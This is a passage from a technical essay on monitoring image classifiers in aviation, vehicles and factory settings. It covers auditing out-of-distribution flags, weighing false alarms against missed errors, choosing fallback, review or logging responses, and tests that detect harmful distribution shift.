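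The detailed rules are still developing. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal, written in response to the EU's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI, and ISO 34503 gives guidelines for specifying the operating domain. Salvi and colleagues used ISO 34503 to write a domain that excludes, among other things, clear nights on city streets when visibility is poor.

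A network may be only slightly more likely to make an error outside its declared domain. In the runway experiment from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, one monitor used no image data and checked only whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved approach. The network failed on 22% of the images that this monitor flagged, compared with 20% of all images. The flags were nearly useless for detecting errors, but they correctly indicated that the aircraft was outside the conditions for which the engineers had designed the network.

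The paper defends rejecting unusual images as a precaution, arguing that heavy fog or sensor noise is rare. That seems reasonable for an aircraft with a pilot who can take over, but less convincing when rejection is itself dangerous, as it was for the drone. False rejections also add up when several monitors run together. Together, the three monitors in the experiment caught 48% of the errors on the standard test set, but they rejected 41% of the images, about three quarters of which the network had classified correctly. The paper concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

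The defence also applies only to flags on inputs outside the tested conditions. In the 100,000-image example, 4,900 of the 6,700 flags (73%) are on ordinary images, for which the engineers already have good evidence. Once they have labelled enough foggy images to measure accuracy in fog, a flag on fog no longer indicates missing evidence. They can add fog to the domain or exclude it, depending on that accuracy.

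### Auditing the flags

An operator can measure how well the flags identify classification errors by having people label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged images. Labelling only flagged images gives error precision but not error recall, because it leaves out the errors that the detector missed.

Suppose the operator in the example labels 400 of each and finds 22 errors among the flagged images and 8 among the unflagged ones. The estimated error rates are 5.5%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, and 2.0%, plus or minus 1.4. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator has to weight the two rates by the size of each group:

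$$0.067 \times 5.5\% + 0.933 \times 2.0\% \approx 2.2\%$$

Simply pooling the 800 images would give 3.75%, which is much too high because flagged images are heavily over-represented.

The uncertainty about unflagged images matters most for recall. Because there are 93,300 of them, an error rate of 2.0% plus or minus 1.4 points means about 600 to 3,100 missed errors. Even if we take the 368 flagged errors as exact, recall could be between 10% and 39%. With 2,000 labelled unflagged images, the range narrows to about 13–22%. The operator should therefore use most of the labelling budget on unflagged images.

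It also helps to estimate accuracy separately for each type of flag. A system with the two thresholds described earlier can sample separately from images flagged only as unfamiliar, only as doubtful, or as both. A third type of flag might indicate that the vehicle has left its declared domain. If predictions are 97% correct with one type of flag and 60% with another, the operator shouldn't treat them alike. Where possible, the operator should also record the cause, such as rain, a dirty lens or a new object, since accuracy may vary a lot within one type.

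Every model update requires repeating the audit. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to a particular model in a particular domain. If retraining halves the classifier's error rate on shifted images to 7.5% and the detector still flags the same images, error precision in the example falls from 5.5% to 3.5%. Retraining usually changes the features too, so the old threshold may no longer flag 5% of ordinary images.

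### Setting the threshold and choosing a response

In the 100,000-image example, rejecting all flagged predictions avoids 368 errors and discards 6,332 correct predictions. This is worthwhile only if accepting an error is more than about 17 times (6,332 divided by 368) as bad as discarding a correct prediction.

Unflagged images have about 48 correct predictions for every error. If an error is more than 48 times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction, the operator should reject the unflagged predictions too, and so not use the classifier at all. The flag therefore changes the best decision only when the ratio is between 17 and 48. A more accurate classifier, or a flag that tracks errors more closely, would widen that range.

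An operator choosing between two thresholds should compare only the images that would be flagged at one but not the other. For TRIM, moving from 50% to 80% error recall catches about 275 more errors and adds 1,340 false alarms, or roughly five per extra error. Moving from 80% to 95% catches about 138 more errors and adds 1,310 false alarms, or between nine and ten per extra error. A team that would tolerate seven false alarms to catch one more error should therefore raise recall to 80% but not to 95%. Yatbaz and colleagues also advise setting the threshold by weighing the consequences of missed errors against those of false alarms.

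These costs depend on what the system does with a flag. There are three common responses:

- **Fallback.** The system acts at once without the prediction, for example by braking, opening a parachute or handing control to a driver. This suits serious errors that leave no time for a second opinion, but false alarms are expensive and can be dangerous.
- **Review.** A person checks the image before anyone relies on the label. At ten seconds each, the 6,700 flags in the example would take almost 19 hours a day, so an operator might review only those that are also doubtful.
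- **Logging.** The system uses the prediction and saves the image for later labelling. False alarms cost little more than storage, but logging does nothing to prevent today's error.

An error precision of 5.5% is probably too low for emergency braking, but it can be acceptable for logging. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose anomaly monitor is connected to a recorder, so engineers can use unfamiliar scenes to improve the model. The monitor identified new objects and unfamiliar behaviour of known objects, although the evaluation so far is only qualitative. A correctly classified image of a dog under a street lamp can still be worth keeping as training data, because it adds a condition the training set lacked.

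### Alarms for shifts that reduce accuracy

A rise in the number of flags shows that conditions have changed, but not whether the classifier has got worse. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tracking shifts in data in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose that the share of shifted images in the example rises from 2% to 5%, so the detector raises 9,250 flags a day instead of 6,700. The same number of flags can go with different error rates, depending on how accurate the classifier is on shifted images. If it is still 85% accurate on them, its overall error rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.7%. If the new shifted images are harder and its accuracy on the whole shifted group is 50%, the overall error rate rises to 4.4%.

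Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a test in 2021 that tracks the error rate itself. It needs labels for some of the images that arrive after deployment. From these it computes a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the running error rate up to time $t$, and compares it with an upper bound $U_0$ on the error rate before deployment. The test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest increase that the operator will tolerate. If $U_0$ is 2.5% and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, an error rate of 2.7% should not trigger an alarm, while a sustained rate of 4.4% will do so once there are enough labels. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check after every batch without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

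Labels are the main expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by combining a small set of true labels with synthetic labels that a second model assigns to many more images. The method still guarantees a limit on false alarms without assumptions about the data. This makes it attractive for a camera that records far more images than people can check.

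Other tests need no new labels. Detectron, by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains further classifiers to match the original classifier's predictions on familiar data but differ from them on a batch of new images. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) explains that this disagreement should be hard to achieve if the new images are within the range where the original classifier generalises. Easy disagreement suggests that the training data do not determine the new images' labels. The test works with fewer than 100 images, so a hospital or fleet operator can use it soon after encountering new conditions.

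*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that such disagreement tests need the training data after deployment and offer no guarantee against false alarms when a shift is harmless. Its method, D3M, provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two related methods. Amoukou and colleagues train a model to estimate the classifier's errors and monitor those estimates. Prinster and colleagues use a test that adapts to mild covariate shift, which lets them reserve alarms for harmful changes.

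However, no label-free test can detect every harmful change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this on tabular data by permuting the class labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector's performance stayed at its no-shift baseline because nothing it could measure had changed. The same would happen with a factory's camera if the factory redefined which scratches count as defects. The pictures would look the same, but many of the old labels would be wrong.

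Leest and colleagues suggest reproducing an observed shift on labelled data to estimate its effect. If images have become darker, an engineer could darken the labelled test set by the same amount and measure accuracy on it. They warn that the same shift can have different causes, such as a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, and that the estimate depends on reproducing the right one. Images may be darker because it is winter or because the lens is dirty, and a dirty lens may also blur them.

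All of these tests apply to a stream or a batch of images. An operator can use them to detect that the classifier has become less accurate, but not to identify which predictions are wrong. To stop individual errors, the operator still needs a score for each image, and labels for a random sample of images to check that the score works.
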